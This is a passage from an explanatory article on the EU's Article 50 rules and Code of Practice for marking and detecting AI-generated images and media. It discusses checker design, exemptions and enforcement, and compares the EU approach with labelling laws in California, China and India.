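Such limits slow an attacker down but may not stop one. If an attack took a thousand requests and a checker allowed 50 a day per account, the attack would take 20 days with one account or one day with 20. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited access, so it is important to verify who belongs to these groups. An attacker who stole one newsroom account could make unlimited requests.

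How a company provides its checker matters even more. The Code lets it publish a specification, release software or run a cloud service. Releasing software makes the mark much easier to remove, because anyone who downloads it can study how it works and test as many altered files as they like. A cloud service keeps the decoder secret and can limit requests.

Yet the Commission's guidelines favour checkers that run on the user's device. They allow companies to rely on their own checkers only until a common one emerges that is "secure, privacy-preserving and locally executable". A reporter with a confidential recording shouldn't have to send it to an AI company, even though the Code requires companies to delete uploaded files immediately after the check. A local checker would also keep working if the company closed. But Fairoze and colleagues found that a mark that anyone can check locally and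 that also survives attack needs better components than anyone has built. For now, the safer choice is local checking for signed metadata, which reveals no secrets, and a cloud service for watermarks.

Giving more detail in a result creates a similar conflict. The Code lets checkers show which parts of a picture AI changed. This helps viewers see that an edit was trivial, but it also gives an attacker more information than a yes or no. The Code encourages companies to give different users different levels of detail, so experts could get the full result and the public a simpler one. Checkers could also give no verdict on borderline files, which greatly reduced attack success in Yao's experiments on detectors. It is unknown whether this would protect watermarks equally well.

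### What the duty leaves out

Article 50 applies to AI systems, including free and open-source ones. It doesn't directly apply to a model released on its own, without the software needed to make it a complete system. The Commission only encourages the developers of such models to build in marking. A company that turns the model into an image app has to mark the output, but someone who runs the model at home can leave the mark out or remove it from the model.

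The Code is lenient with open releases in other ways. It exempts software that runs locally from the duty to keep signing keys secret, because anyone who has the program may be able to extract the key. Open-source developers don't have to forbid people from removing metadata marks, only advise against it in the documentation.

Private individuals have no duty to label deepfakes they make for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission's examples include deepfakes that people post on social media. Platforms that only distribute content have no duties under Article 50 either, so they don't breach it by stripping the signed record from every upload. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks, and very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation.

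Some AI edits need no mark because they count as standard editing or don't substantially alter the content. The examples in the guidelines include noise reduction, minor cropping, removing dust spots and blurring faces. Removing a person or object requires a mark if it changes the meaning of the picture. An editing tool can't easily determine this, because it performs the same operation whether the photojournalist erases litter, which changes nothing important, or a banner, which might change the whole story. A cautious company will probably mark both edits, which leaves authentic pictures open to the misleading labels described earlier.

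The list of exempt edits also includes "deleting and obscuring backgrounds". This is harmless in a product photograph, but the background of a news picture may show where the event took place. An unmarked picture may therefore have been significantly edited with AI, even when every company involved has followed the guidelines.

The most obvious gap is that a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service won't add a mark just because Article 50 requires it. The law can still raise the share of fakes that carry one. If half the pictures an editor checks are fake, raising that share from 60% to 90% lowers the chance that an unmarked picture is fake from 29% to 9%. A newsroom targeted by careful forgers would benefit much less, because few of the fakes it receives would come from services that mark their output.

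### The case for a flexible standard

Bontcheva and colleagues judge the layers together, instead of requiring each one to succeed alone, because no single technique meets all four legal requirements. Since the technology is changing quickly, they think a company with a better method should be free to use it. They also argue that small companies need simpler ways to comply, and that a car's navigation system, whose output can't leave the vehicle, doesn't need the same marks as a public image generator. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* shows that the drafters had already relaxed the duties in their second version, in March.

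A numerical threshold would also be hard to write. One figure could hardly suit a paragraph of text, a phone call and a feature film. Without an agreed set of attacks, a company could reach almost any figure by testing against easy ones. If regulators required marks to survive every attack, all providers would fail, and the law would either stop them from operating or go unenforced. A breakable mark on nearly every picture probably does more to limit casual misuse than a near-perfect mark on a few.

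These are good arguments against a fixed threshold for now, but they don't justify keeping the results private. A sensible first change would be for regulators to require each company to publish its detection rate after the operations the Code already names, at a stated false positive rate. They could also require companies to let outsiders attack their systems. Companies would still be free to choose their methods, and buyers and newsrooms could see which ones work. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages signatories to develop public benchmarks through a task force, and it provides for a review at least every two years by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI.

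### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act took effect alongside the European rules. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker worked on it with EU lawmakers. At first, the Act covered only providers with more than a million monthly visitors or users. A new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. SB 1000 also rewrote the rules on detection tools and provenance data.

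California's act does more than Article 50 for authentic media. The European rules on marking synthetic output do little to help a photographer prove that her picture is real. Amendments from 2025 extended California's act to large online platforms, sites that host generative AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices. This matters because many marks are lost on platforms, and evidence of authenticity has to start with the camera.

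China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also give platforms a larger role. Providers must add visible labels and hidden metadata, while watermarks are encouraged but not compulsory. Platforms must check for the metadata and label any item that contains it. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares that AI made the item, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If the platform itself finds signs of AI generation, it labels the item as suspected. These graded labels reflect the strength of the evidence better than a single "AI" tag, but the "suspected" label may depend on detector results, which are the easiest evidence to defeat and the most likely to harm an honest photographer.

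India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media have to label it and embed permanent metadata or a similar record of origin, as far as is technically feasible. However, metadata can be removed. Large social media platforms have to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. This check pushes platforms towards detectors, with the same risk to authentic pictures.

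### Who has signed, and who is enforcing

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the EU Code that covers marking and detection, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux. Midjourney, Stability AI and the developer of Grok are not on the list. Companies may comply by other means, so their absence doesn't show that they are breaking the law. Adobe, which already digitally signs its AI output, isn't on the list either. Companies outside the Code must show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

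Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, but these went to providers of general-purpose AI models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public by early December, which is unsurprising because most existing systems had until that week to comply. In California, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported on missing tools within weeks of the law's start date.

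The AI Office supervises companies that build their image or voice systems on their own general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most others, and some may not be ready. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March only eight of the 27 member states had given the Commission their single point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August.

Anyone affected by a suspected breach can complain to these authorities. The photojournalist could complain if a company's checker wrongly labelled her picture as AI-generated, since a reliable checker has to distinguish the company's output from other content. But there is no fixed limit on false positives, so the authority would have to decide how many such errors the law allows.
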